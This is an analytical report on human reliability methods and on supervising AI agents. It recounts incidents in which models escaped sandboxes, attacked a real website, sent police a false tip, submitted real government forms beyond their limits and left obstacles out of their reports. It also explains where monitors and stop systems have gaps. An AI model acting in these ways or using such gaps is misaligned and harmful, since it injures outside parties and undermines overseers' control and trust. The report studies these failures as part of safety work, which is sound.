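Most of the numbers come from THERP. The base rate for diagnosis is its estimate of how often a control room crew would fail to diagnose an abnormal event within 30 minutes. The base rate for action goes back to a 1975 government study of reactor safety, which estimated that someone who had decided correctly would still operate a switch wrongly about one time in a thousand.

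To get the multipliers, the developers looked for THERP tasks that resembled each rating. For a poor interface they chose valve operation. In THERP, the chance of selecting the wrong valve is 0.001 when the labels are clear and 0.01 when they are unclear, which gives a multiplier of 10. SPAR-H uses the same 10 for diagnosis, so in the worked example the multiplier for an out-of-sight gauge comes from an estimate about valve labels.

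The multiplier for work processes is based on weaker evidence. In 1995 the developers knew from research that teamwork affected performance, but had no figures linking it to error rates. They reasoned that a crew that communicated badly would do about as well as one with poor training or no procedures, so they gave poor work processes the same multiplier of 10. They later aligned the multiplier with HEART, a European method based on a database of error rates, and used their own judgement to set different values for diagnosis and action. They also relied mainly on judgement for the new multipliers for good conditions, because THERP had no ready way to give credit for them.

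SPAR-H's developers did not always follow THERP's figures, even where they existed. THERP puts the chance of a wrong diagnosis under extreme stress at 0.25, while SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 gives 0.05. THERP's writers had warned that there was little data, partly because it would be unethical to put people under that much stress in an experiment. Boring and Blackman, who work at the laboratory that developed SPAR-H, conclude that the method is useful for organising judgements about risk but does not guarantee valid estimates.

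### Predictions against real crews

The largest test took place in a full-scale control room simulator at Halden in Norway. Fourteen licensed crews each dealt with an easy and a difficult version of two kinds of accident. Thirteen teams of analysts, using various methods, predicted how likely crews were to fail at 15 tasks in these scenarios. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes how the organisers kept the comparison blind. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, the staff who analysed their performance did not see the predictions, and the people who reviewed the predictions finished before seeing the results.

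In the easy version of one scenario, a burst steam generator tube, all 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator. In the difficult version, some of the radiation instruments had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not manage it. With hindsight, an analyst can easily get this result from SPAR-H. Failed instruments count as a missing or misleading interface, which multiplies the base rate for diagnosis, 0.01, by 50 to give 0.5. But an analyst who had expected the crews to cope with the remaining instruments would have rated the interface as ordinary and predicted 0.01, so this one judgement changes the prediction fifty-fold.

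The methods used by the analysts at Halden gave very different probabilities for the same tasks, although all the analysts had the same detailed descriptions. For the hardest tasks, where the evidence was strongest, some predictions were much too optimistic. Many analyses also put the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty, and some gave probabilities less than ten times apart to tasks that differed greatly in difficulty. No method was consistently the best. None was consistently cautious either, which matters because regulators often use a simple method for a first estimate, assuming that it will err on the safe side.

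NRC attributes part of the optimism to analysts who correctly identified the conditions that would trouble a crew but did not reflect them in their numbers. Another cause was the common assumption that good emergency procedures lead every crew to follow the same course of action. In the second kind of accident, the steam generators lost their water supply, and in the difficult version two of the three water-level readings were also wrong. Some crews focused so closely on the procedure for restoring the supply that they did not notice the generators were drying out. Crews also differed in their sense of urgency and in how willing they were to act on their own knowledge, but most of the methods assume an average crew.

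The analysts were too pessimistic about what would happen after a first failure. Every crew that started emergency cooling too late to stop the generators drying out still started it in time to prevent core damage. Most analysts had expected the first mistake to make a second one much more likely, but the crews got new information as the plant's condition changed.

Fourteen crews are too few to check a small probability. If none of them fails at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19 per cent, so the results on easy tasks cannot show whether a base rate of 1 per cent is right. The study also compared tasks rather than repairs. The results with failed instruments show that taking away information can do great harm, but nobody improved a crew's procedures or communication and ran the scenario again, so the evidence does not test the kind of ranking in the worked example.

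The NRC followed this with a smaller study at an American plant, published in 2016, to see whether analysts using the same method agreed. Nine teams used four methods to predict the performance of four crews. Unlike the Halden analysts, they could visit the plant, watch a training session and interview the trainers. They still disagreed significantly on every task, but less than at Halden, and most of their predictions ranked the tasks in roughly the right order. Teams using SPAR-H agreed with each other less than teams using ASEP, a simplified form of THERP. Some of the disagreement arose because analysts estimated the time a task needed differently and attributed difficulties to different conditions. They also formed different impressions from their interviews. Four crews are too few to test the accuracy of the predictions well, so the study is better evidence of how consistent analysts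 are.

### Conditions that depend on one another

SPAR-H's formula treats the eight conditions as separate, but they often have a common cause. Whaley and colleagues point out that lack of time, a complicated task or poor training often causes stress. If a crew has barely five minutes to act, an analyst could multiply the error rate by 10 for lack of time, by 5 for complexity and by 5 again for extreme stress, a 250-fold increase because of one deadline. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to decide which condition is the main cause and to count another only if it makes errors more likely in its own right. This is sensible advice, but two analysts may reasonably choose different causes, as the American study found.

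Measuring the multipliers would not necessarily remove the double counting. Suppose poor procedures make errors five times as likely and poor work processes make them twice as likely, but the two always occur together because badly run plants have both. A researcher who studied each condition separately would find ten times as many errors in both cases. Multiplying the two results would give 100, but the true combined multiplier is 10. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) examine this problem for SPAR-H in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*.

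Multiplying the factors does allow for one kind of interaction between them. If the interface is ordinary, mending poor work processes reduces the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 0.02 to 0.01. If the interface is poor, it reduces the chance from 0.2 to 0.1, ten times the reduction. The staffing and the radar work at Überlingen interacted similarly. But the formula fixes the size of the interaction in advance, without any evidence about the two conditions involved. It also assumes that improving a condition can never make things worse. A table of this kind cannot represent two safeguards that contradict each other, as TCAS and the controller did.

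Errors can also depend on one another. If each of two people misses a fault one time in a hundred, an analyst who treats them as independent will expect both to miss it only one time in ten thousand. Whaley and colleagues warn against assuming independence when the checker stands behind the operator, the two know and trust each other, and the check does not involve a form. In general, they think errors are linked when they come from the same mistaken idea of the situation. They suggest never setting a single error probability below 1 in 100,000. An estimate of one in a million is not credible because a man in his forties has about that chance of dying of a heart attack in any hour.

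Researchers have tried several ways around the independence problem. Groth (2009), in a doctoral dissertation, found that almost every set of conditions contained some that overlapped, and that few methods allowed for the overlap. She proposed a causal model, which represents how one condition affects another, so it can show poor training raising stress without counting the training twice. The model needs many more numbers, however, because someone has to estimate the strength of every link.

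Other methods leave out the multipliers. Analysts using ATHEANA, an American method, or the French MERMOS write accounts of how conditions could combine to make a crew fail, then have experts judge how likely each account is. At Halden these accounts often matched what the crews did, especially when the difficulty was in diagnosis, but the probabilities were no more reliable. It is also hard to trace how the experts got from an account to its probability. The NRC concluded that a hybrid was worth trying and worked with the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, on IDHEAS, which is meant to combine a detailed account of possible failures with a structured calculation that different analysts can repeat.

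Another option is to add conditions, and some methods now have 50 or more. In a separate paper, Boring doubts that the longer lists have clearly improved the analysis.

### A table for people who supervise software agents

To build a similar table for software agents, researchers would first need a precise definition of failure, such as a supervisor not stopping a harmful action within the intervention window. They would then need a base rate, which they could measure by planting known faults in an agent's work and counting how many the supervisors miss under good conditions.

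Smaller effects take more trials to detect. Suppose supervisors with a good display miss 1 fault in 100, and a poor display doubles this, the same multiplier that SPAR-H gives for poor work processes. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 trials with each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A tenfold effect would take only about 100 with each. Both numbers would be lower if supervisors missed far more than 1 fault in 100.

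Some of SPAR-H's conditions would carry over to supervising agents, but its list was written for control rooms. It has no condition for how many agents one person supervises, how far the supervisor trusts them, or whether an action waits for approval or goes ahead unless somebody objects. Researchers would have to test the most important conditions in combination as well as singly. Eight conditions with only two ratings each make 256 combinations, so they could probably test only the pairs that seem most likely to interact, such as a heavy workload and a poor display.

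The interface would be particularly hard to rate. Unless it fails, a gauge in a power plant works the same way whatever the operator is trying to diagnose. But when a supervisor reads the agent's own summary, a fault in the agent can make that summary wrong, so the interface and the fault are not independent.

Agents also change much faster than reactors. A multiplier measured with one model may be wrong for its successor, which may make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to spot. The table would need a date, a list of the agents it covers and regular retesting. Before anyone relied on it to choose between repairs, several teams should use it to predict the results of new trials without seeing those results, as the analysts at Halden did. The trials should include the repairs themselves, such as a better display for one group of supervisors and a lighter workload for another.

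## Human supervision of software agents now in use

People already supervise software agents every day. Some give an agent a task on their own computer and remain responsible for it. Others work for companies that run very large numbers of agents, often to train or test them, and can look at only a small part of what the agents do.

### Who watches and who may stop an agent

When one person uses one agent, the organisation is simple. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-group leader whose agent sorts her mail, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She sets its purpose, watches it, can switch it off and answers for what it sends. She can't check every item beforehand without losing the time the agent was meant to save. If she reviews the mail only at the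 end of the month, she may learn too late that a journalist has seen unpublished results.

Companies divide these jobs among more people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs automatic monitors on its most capable models in most settings, including all internal use with tools, and human reviewers see the alerts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes an internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but states only that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee. Researchers and monitoring software can both order a research job to stop, so a program holds some of the decision rights. A wrongly stopped job wastes computing time, which is much less worrying than a Patriot battery that may fire by itself.

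The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, through step-by-step records of what its models did. Anthropic was looking for models that had reached the open internet when they should not have. A reviewer who spent one minute on each transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years. At this scale, the number of agents per person means little. Only software can read that much, so in practice people supervise the monitors and learn about an agent when a monitor flags it. They may never learn of a fault that no monitor checks for.

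Ordinary companies seem to be less prepared. Telukunta and colleagues cite industry surveys in which about one enterprise in five had a mature system for governing its agents. They also scored 35 publicly documented deployments on their own five-level scale and placed all of them in the lowest band. The low scores are partly a result of the method, because the scale gives most of the weight to a deployment's weakest area. Companies may also do more than they publish.

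### Approving, interrupting and setting limits beforehand

Many agents ask the user for approval before actions such as changing a file. Users who find this tedious can often switch on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

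Experienced users therefore seem to stop checking each action beforehand and instead watch the work as it happens, stepping in when something looks wrong. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, they move from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, towards level 7, where it acts and then reports, except that they can still interrupt.

The figures can't show whether this supervision works. A user may interrupt to prevent damage, or only to add a detail they forgot to mention. People who stay for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten; their work may suit the agent better. Experienced users let 91 per cent of turns run without interruption, which could reflect either well-founded trust or over-reliance. To tell which, researchers would have to know how many of those turns contained a mistake.

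Two other studies from 2026, by Dhanorkar and colleagues and by Huq and colleagues, found that people's oversight of agents was selective and anticipatory. Selective oversight means checking some actions and letting others pass. Anticipatory oversight starts before anything has gone wrong, for example when a person narrows a task before handing it over.

Baum and colleagues start from Sheridan's account of a supervisor's job, which has five parts: planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Because people monitor badly over long periods, Baum and colleagues argue that supervisors of agents should put more effort into planning, teaching and learning. The supervisor writes down rules, values and *escalation conditions*, the circumstances in which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards the supervisor reads the logs and revises the rules.

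A research-group leader might tell her agent to answer students' questions about deadlines, never mention unpublished work, and forward her anything from a journalist. She would then read perhaps five messages a day instead of several hundred. Her supervision would be only as good as these instructions, though. If a journalist wrote from a private address without mentioning a newspaper, the agent might treat the message as routine.

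### Limits, logs and alarms

Supervision tools differ mainly in how much they rely on a person noticing something. *Permissions* set which tools an agent may use and on what, so that it can, for example, read a folder but not delete it. A *sandbox* is a closed-off computing environment that keeps an agent away from other systems. When engineers have set them up properly, both work whether or not anyone is watching. A log records every step but prevents nothing, and helps only if somebody reads it in time.

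A monitor reads the agent's steps for the supervisor and raises an alarm. Somebody still has to respond, unless engineers have connected the monitor to something that can stop the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a system that the company connected in this way. The software looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape a testing environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Nobody has to react within the intervention window, because the agent is already in a safe state when the alarm goes off.

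In July, Anthropic found that testers had been wrong to rely on a sandbox in some tests of Claude's hacking ability. They had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The earliest incident reported that month dated from April, and Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months before anyone found it.

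### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, five days before that review began, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers this case and others.

| 2026 | What happened | Factor that failed |
|---|---|---|
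| Before 18 July | Testers have Claude invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages | Procedure: random choice let in a police site |
| Before 18 July | Testers forbid several risky actions, but not submitting forms | Procedure: a gap in the rules |
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | Claude fills in the form and sends it | Technology: nothing blocked a real submission |
| 18 July | The police website marks the tip as spam | None: the filter worked |
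| 18 July to 28 September | The transcript goes unnoticed | Organisation: reviewers were reading other tests first |
| 28 September to 7 October | Anthropic checks the case, then tells the police | Procedure: slow incident reporting |

The testers had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These rules cover obvious ways to cause trouble on an unfamiliar website, but none of them applied to the tip form. It asked for no account or payment, and Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the sender claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

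No one approved the message, because the test was automatic. Blocking every form in the browsing tool would have stopped it whatever the instructions said, whereas forbidding forms in the instructions might not have been enough. In another test, the testers asked the same model to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The instruction depended on the model recognising which click was the last one.

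The only safeguard that worked was the police's spam filter. The police did not say why it caught the message. If the filter had missed it, detectives might have spent time on an invented witness while Anthropic held the record of the invention.

Seventy-two days passed before Anthropic found that record. Its review began with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection and later widened to tests that used live websites on purpose, as *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, on the Japanese site @IT, explains. The order was reasonable, since a model that attacks a real company does more harm than one that sends a bad tip. The monitor Anthropic described in August would probably not have helped, because it looked for escapes and unexpected internet access, and this model was on a website its testers had sent it to.

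Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". According to @IT, Anthropic told them on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. Philadelphia's police say they were told on 7 October and met the company the next day. On either date, checking before reporting left the police without a warning for more than a week. According to The Insider's Russian report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the US administration has since required AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents, and Claude had also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the State Department's website.

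Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its October report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. One unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy was not available, it found the real form and submitted that. Persistence does not explain the false tip very well, because nothing was in Claude's way. From the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anybody, but says further analysis could change this view.

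Anthropic ended the test that produced the tip and disconnected all its internal evaluations from the live internet until it is satisfied with the safeguards. It also tightened the limits on its web tools and added automatic detection. The new safeguards blocked every incident in the report when Anthropic tested them, according to a Russian article, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). This is a weak test, because engineers who know which incidents a safeguard has to catch can build it to catch them. The next unintended action may not resemble these incidents, just as the police form did not resemble an attack.

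### OpenAI's pause and the 35-second halt

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in its sandbox restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The gap was in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, according to the Chinese site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A monitor quickly detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

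Two pieces of technology failed, the sandbox and the automatic stop. The monitor worked, and so did the organisational arrangement that assigned a reviewer to back it up. But the reviewer seems to have had no clear procedure to follow if the automatic stop did not act. The staff may have taken its failure to act to mean that no stop was necessary, much as the F-15 pilots over Iraq could take the silence of the officer on duty as permission.

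OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In November it described several longer-lasting changes. It had begun some of them after its agents got out of a cybersecurity test in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Change | Factor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 11-day pause | Organisation: managers used their authority to stop work | It ended, so it protects nothing now |
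| No live internet during frontier training | Technology | Agents that employees use still have wider access |
| Halt within 35 seconds of an order | Technology | Somebody or something must first give the order |
| Approved safety case for research jobs in which models act as agents | Procedure | How good the argument is |
| Safety review before a model moves to wider use | Procedure | How readily reviewers refuse |
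| Four outside assessors | Organisation | They can report a problem, but OpenAI has to act on it |

The halt system is called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's software obtains an identification number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
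3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. Once a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the engine refuses all further requests from that job.

A stop can need up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engines briefly store recent permissions instead of checking each request. OpenAI put the stop in the engines because researchers constantly change their own programs, whereas every job must pass through the same few engines. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request. OpenAI has chosen the same default as the railway signaller, and accepts that a fault in one service could halt its research.

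The 35 seconds are counted from the arrival of the stop order, whereas most of the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September came before anybody gave one. If a reviewer took 20 minutes to decide, the job would keep running for 20 minutes and 35 seconds. Control Room fixes the old problem of stop orders that did not take effect, and a monitor can now give the order itself, but a reviewer who is unsure whether to stop a job can still take hours.

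The system also stops only the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of the research program may keep running. If an agent had already started a script that copied files, the script would presumably continue. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Researchers who lose a day's work to false alarms will press for a less sensitive monitor, and managers may agree, just as practical drift over Iraq began with equally reasonable requests.

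The assessors may reveal some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will see records of flagged behaviour and interventions, while METR, a non-profit evaluator, will examine monitoring on the company's largest training run of one kind. People outside the company may be more willing than colleagues to report a careless reviewer.

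The safety case comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where operators must give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. Still, a research job in which models act as agents must be linked to an approved case, so somebody has to write down why the job is safe before it starts. Nobody had done this for either of the arrangements that combined at Überlingen, the lone controller and the radar work.

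The protections also change as a model moves towards wider use. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. Employees can later give the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model behaving well, on system-level controls and on live monitoring. The sandbox, which is the strongest limit, no longer applies just when the model gets access to things it could damage, so the review before that stage has to be correct.

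### When the agent writes the report

Supervisors learn much of what they know about an agent's work from the agent itself. A person who reads an agent's summary leaves the agent to do the sensing and processing steps of Lawson's control loop, and often part of the comparing step, because the agent also reports whether it finished the task.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two models, released in November, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, so a supervisor would learn less from their reports. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

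Suppose an agent moving a customer database can't find the file with the 2019 records, moves everything else and reports that the move is complete. The supervisor might notice a false figure in the report, but an omission gives them nothing to question. Similarly, at Überlingen, nothing on the controller's screen showed that the visual warning was missing.

Suppose also that the agent meets an obstacle in 10 tasks out of 100 and leaves it out of the report in 3 of them. The supervisor sees 7 reports of trouble and 93 that look fine, 3 of which are wrong. Checking a random tenth of the 93 would, on average, turn up about one hidden problem in every three batches. If the agent improves and meets only 5 obstacles but leaves out 4, its work is better, but the supervisor hears of one problem instead of seven. They may reasonably conclude that the agent needs less checking, although the number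 of hidden problems has risen from three to four.

Honest reports can also be wrong. The Claude models that attacked real websites had been told they were in a simulation, so an honest report from them would probably have described the targets as simulated. Investigators also cannot reliably establish a model's motives from its own explanation alone, as Anthropic warns in its October report.

A supervisor therefore needs some evidence that does not pass through the agent. Bainbridge's advice to check the effect of an operator's actions works well here. A simple program can count the records in the old and new databases, and a missing year will show up whatever the agent reports. Logs of the agent's tool use are also more reliable than its summary, provided that software outside the agent writes them. Supervisors can also have a second model read the logs, but Telukunta and colleagues warn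 that agents built on the same underlying model tend to fail in the same ways. Two copies of one model may be no more independent as checkers than two colleagues who share a mistaken idea of the situation.

### Whether mission command suits agents

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that commanders direct military robots through mission command, as they do people. The commander would state the purpose and the limits and leave the rest to the machine. People debating autonomous weapons usually call for "meaningful human control", under which a trained operator understands the system, can intervene in time, and works within a framework that makes somebody accountable. Hepworth and colleagues think this suits machines that need close direction, but that requiring an operator who can always intervene removes the advantage of a machine meant to act faster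 than people can, or to work where the enemy jams its radio link.

Hepworth and colleagues examine which principles of mission command apply to machines, using ratings from Bunker (2020). Competence and the acceptance of risk apply. Shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative apply in some circumstances. Mutual trust does not apply, because a machine can't trust its commander. Hepworth and colleagues replace trust with confidence, which the commander gains from seeing the machine perform reliably and from its training and certification for that kind of mission.

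In one fictional example, a commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital on a self-driving vehicle, chooses one of three routes it proposes, and tells it to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if the enemy becomes more likely to detect it, and must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if it takes a detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track makes it slow down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and it does not ask the commander first. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to notify the commander but has no signal, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it partway through.

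Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative. It also closely resembles what Anthropic calls persistence, because the vehicle went past a restriction when it could not otherwise finish its task. A reader approves of the detour because everybody involved would agree that saving a life matters more than a few minutes' delay. The model that submitted a real government form also put completing its task ahead of a limit, but its testers did not share that ranking. Nobody had told either machine what to do if its goal conflicted with a limit and no answer came.

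Human subordinates understand much of this ranking without being told. Baum and colleagues explain that they learn a manager's plans and values through training, shared experience and conversation, and that the manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. They think none of these channels works reliably with an AI agent, so the supervisor has to write down what a colleague would already know. An order to the vehicle could say that the 5 per cent limit no longer applies if the soldier's life is at risk, and an order to the testing agent could say that it must never touch a real form, even if the test fails as a result. This makes orders longer, whereas the Marine Corps likes mission orders because they are short.

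Baum and colleagues also identify four points where this kind of delegation can fail: writing the rules, translating them into a form the agent can use, the agent's compliance, and the inspection afterwards. The testers in the Philadelphia case failed at writing the rules when they left out forms, and Anthropic failed at inspection when it took 72 days to notice. The model that was told to stop before the final submission failed at compliance, and even a better-worded purpose might not correct that.

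The argument for mission command is also weaker for office software than for robots in combat. An agent moving a customer database usually has a working connection to its supervisor, and waiting an hour for an answer rarely leads to a death. The agent can usually stop and ask, or continue with a part of the task that does not depend on the answer. Mission command fits the reversible parts of a task, such as drafting and searching, where the supervisor cares about the result and can discard a bad one. Irreversible actions are safer when permissions block them until someone approves than when the agent has only a well-explained intent to guide it.

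Telukunta and colleagues suggest basing an agent's autonomy on its record. An organisation sets an error budget, say 10 bad decisions in every 1,000, and reduces the agent's autonomy as the budget is used up. An agent that has made 8 might need approval before each action again. Commanders similarly give more latitude to officers who have earned it, but an agent's record can become out of date overnight when its developer replaces the model. The supervisor would then have to restart the count. The count also depends on finding the agent's bad decisions, including any it left out of its reports.

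Someone still has to answer for what the agent does on its own. Hepworth and colleagues argue that people are always responsible because human decisions lie behind every deployment of such a machine, and they would hold the military unit to account through its existing rules. Baum and colleagues think the person who set the agent's limits must answer for its acts even when nobody was careless, because that person could have taken precautions. On their view, Anthropic would owe the Philadelphia police an explanation even if every rule in the test had looked sensible in July.

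## Testing whether human oversight works

If the people who deploy an agent have to answer for what it does, they need to find out beforehand whether they can stop it. Having someone on duty does not guarantee that they can. When the F-15 pilots attacked the Black Hawks over Iraq, an officer with the authority to stop them was listening on the radio. Human oversight is the deliberate monitoring of a system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Its success depends on those people and on the organisation, procedures and technology around them, so a test has to cover all four. Governments have begun to require oversight, but their rules don't specify how to measure it.

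### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or helping to run critical infrastructure. The rules cover an agent that does one of these jobs, but probably not one that moves a customer database.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires companies that build a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret the output, and ignore or reverse it. They must also be able to bring the system to a stop in a safe state and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

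The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk, report serious incidents immediately and keep the logs for at least six months.

| Factor | Duty in the AI Act | What a test would have to measure |
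|---|---|---|
| People | Competence, training, awareness of automation bias | How many plausible-looking mistakes they notice |
| Organisation | Authority and support for the overseers | Whether they still refuse requests under deadline pressure |
| Procedure | Suspending a risky system, reporting incidents | Time from the first sign of trouble to suspension and to the report |
| Technology | Usable displays, logs, a stop that ends in a safe state | The state of the system after somebody stops it halfway through a task |

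The right-hand column is not in the Act, and neither article sets a pass mark. An employer might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a half-hour course, but a person who understands the bias can still approve whatever the machine suggests. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisation chart as proof that they have assigned oversight, but a chart does not show whether the person in the role has ever refused a request.

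The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities. Two checkers who compare the same blurred photographs may make the same mistake, so an inspector would have to test them as a pair.

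These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were running late. Except for systems meant for public authorities, a system already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

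The American rule for weapons is looser. In June 2026, the Pentagon's directive required reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make sure that their design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, adds that a presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. The word "appropriate" leaves the level of judgement open. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

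In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always "in the loop" for critical decisions. But "in the loop" does not specify whether that person could stop a bad action within the intervention window.

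### Layers and standards of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a testable definition: oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from an AI system less likely and less severe. Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields developed the paper's framework after a 2025 seminar in Germany.

A system under human oversight can be divided into a task layer and an oversight layer. In a hospital, the task layer might consist of software that flags bleeding in head scans, the radiologists who use it, and the hospital's rules for using it. The oversight layer might consist of a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for a decline in accuracy, the software that helps them, and the time they have for the work. One person can have a role in both layers. A radiologist who corrects the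 software's mistake is overseeing the software as well as using it.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight itself into layers, which mostly work at different speeds:

- *Real-time oversight* stops or corrects a single output before it does harm.
- *Systemic oversight* looks at many outputs, often over days or weeks, and leads to changes in the software, the staff's work or the organisation.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts, for example when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining of the software.

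Testing one layer of oversight does not show whether another works. The false tip to the Philadelphia police had no real-time oversight, and Anthropic's systemic oversight found it after 72 days. That discovery came too late to stop the tip, though it could help prevent others.

Gaube and colleagues then set three increasingly demanding standards of effectiveness. The first is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Testers can make the system fail partway through a job and measure how well the person finishes it. Results from normal operation would mislead them, because Onnasch's meta-analysis associated more automation with better routine performance but worse recovery from failures.

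*Error detection* requires the overseer to notice bad output while the system still appears to be working, and to decide whether to override it.

*Synergy* means that a person and a system do better together than either does alone, so testers have to measure all three. Suppose an agent alone gets 940 of 1,000 decisions right and a person alone gets 900. Together, the person corrects 40 of the agent's 60 mistakes but wrongly overrules 50 of its good decisions, which leaves 930 right. The person has caught two-thirds of the mistakes, but the pair still does worse than the agent alone. The organisation might reasonably keep the person anyway if the 40 mistakes were dangerous and the 50 wrong overrulings only caused delay, a difference that a simple count of correct decisions doesn't show.

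When oversight fails a test, the next step is to find out why. Gaube and colleagues list five conditions for success, and earlier cases illustrate what happens without each:

- *The information is available.* At Überlingen, the visual warning had disappeared from the controller's screens.
- *The overseer detects it.* The operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation overlooked aircraft that were waiting for them.
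- *The overseer interprets it correctly.* The F-15 pilots saw the helicopters and took them for Iraqi ones.
- *The overseer is able to act.* General Dallaire lacked the authority.
- *The intervention works in practice.* OpenAI's automatic stop did not act in September 2026.

Each case needs a different remedy, because more training would not have restored the warning at Überlingen and a better display would not have given Dallaire more authority.

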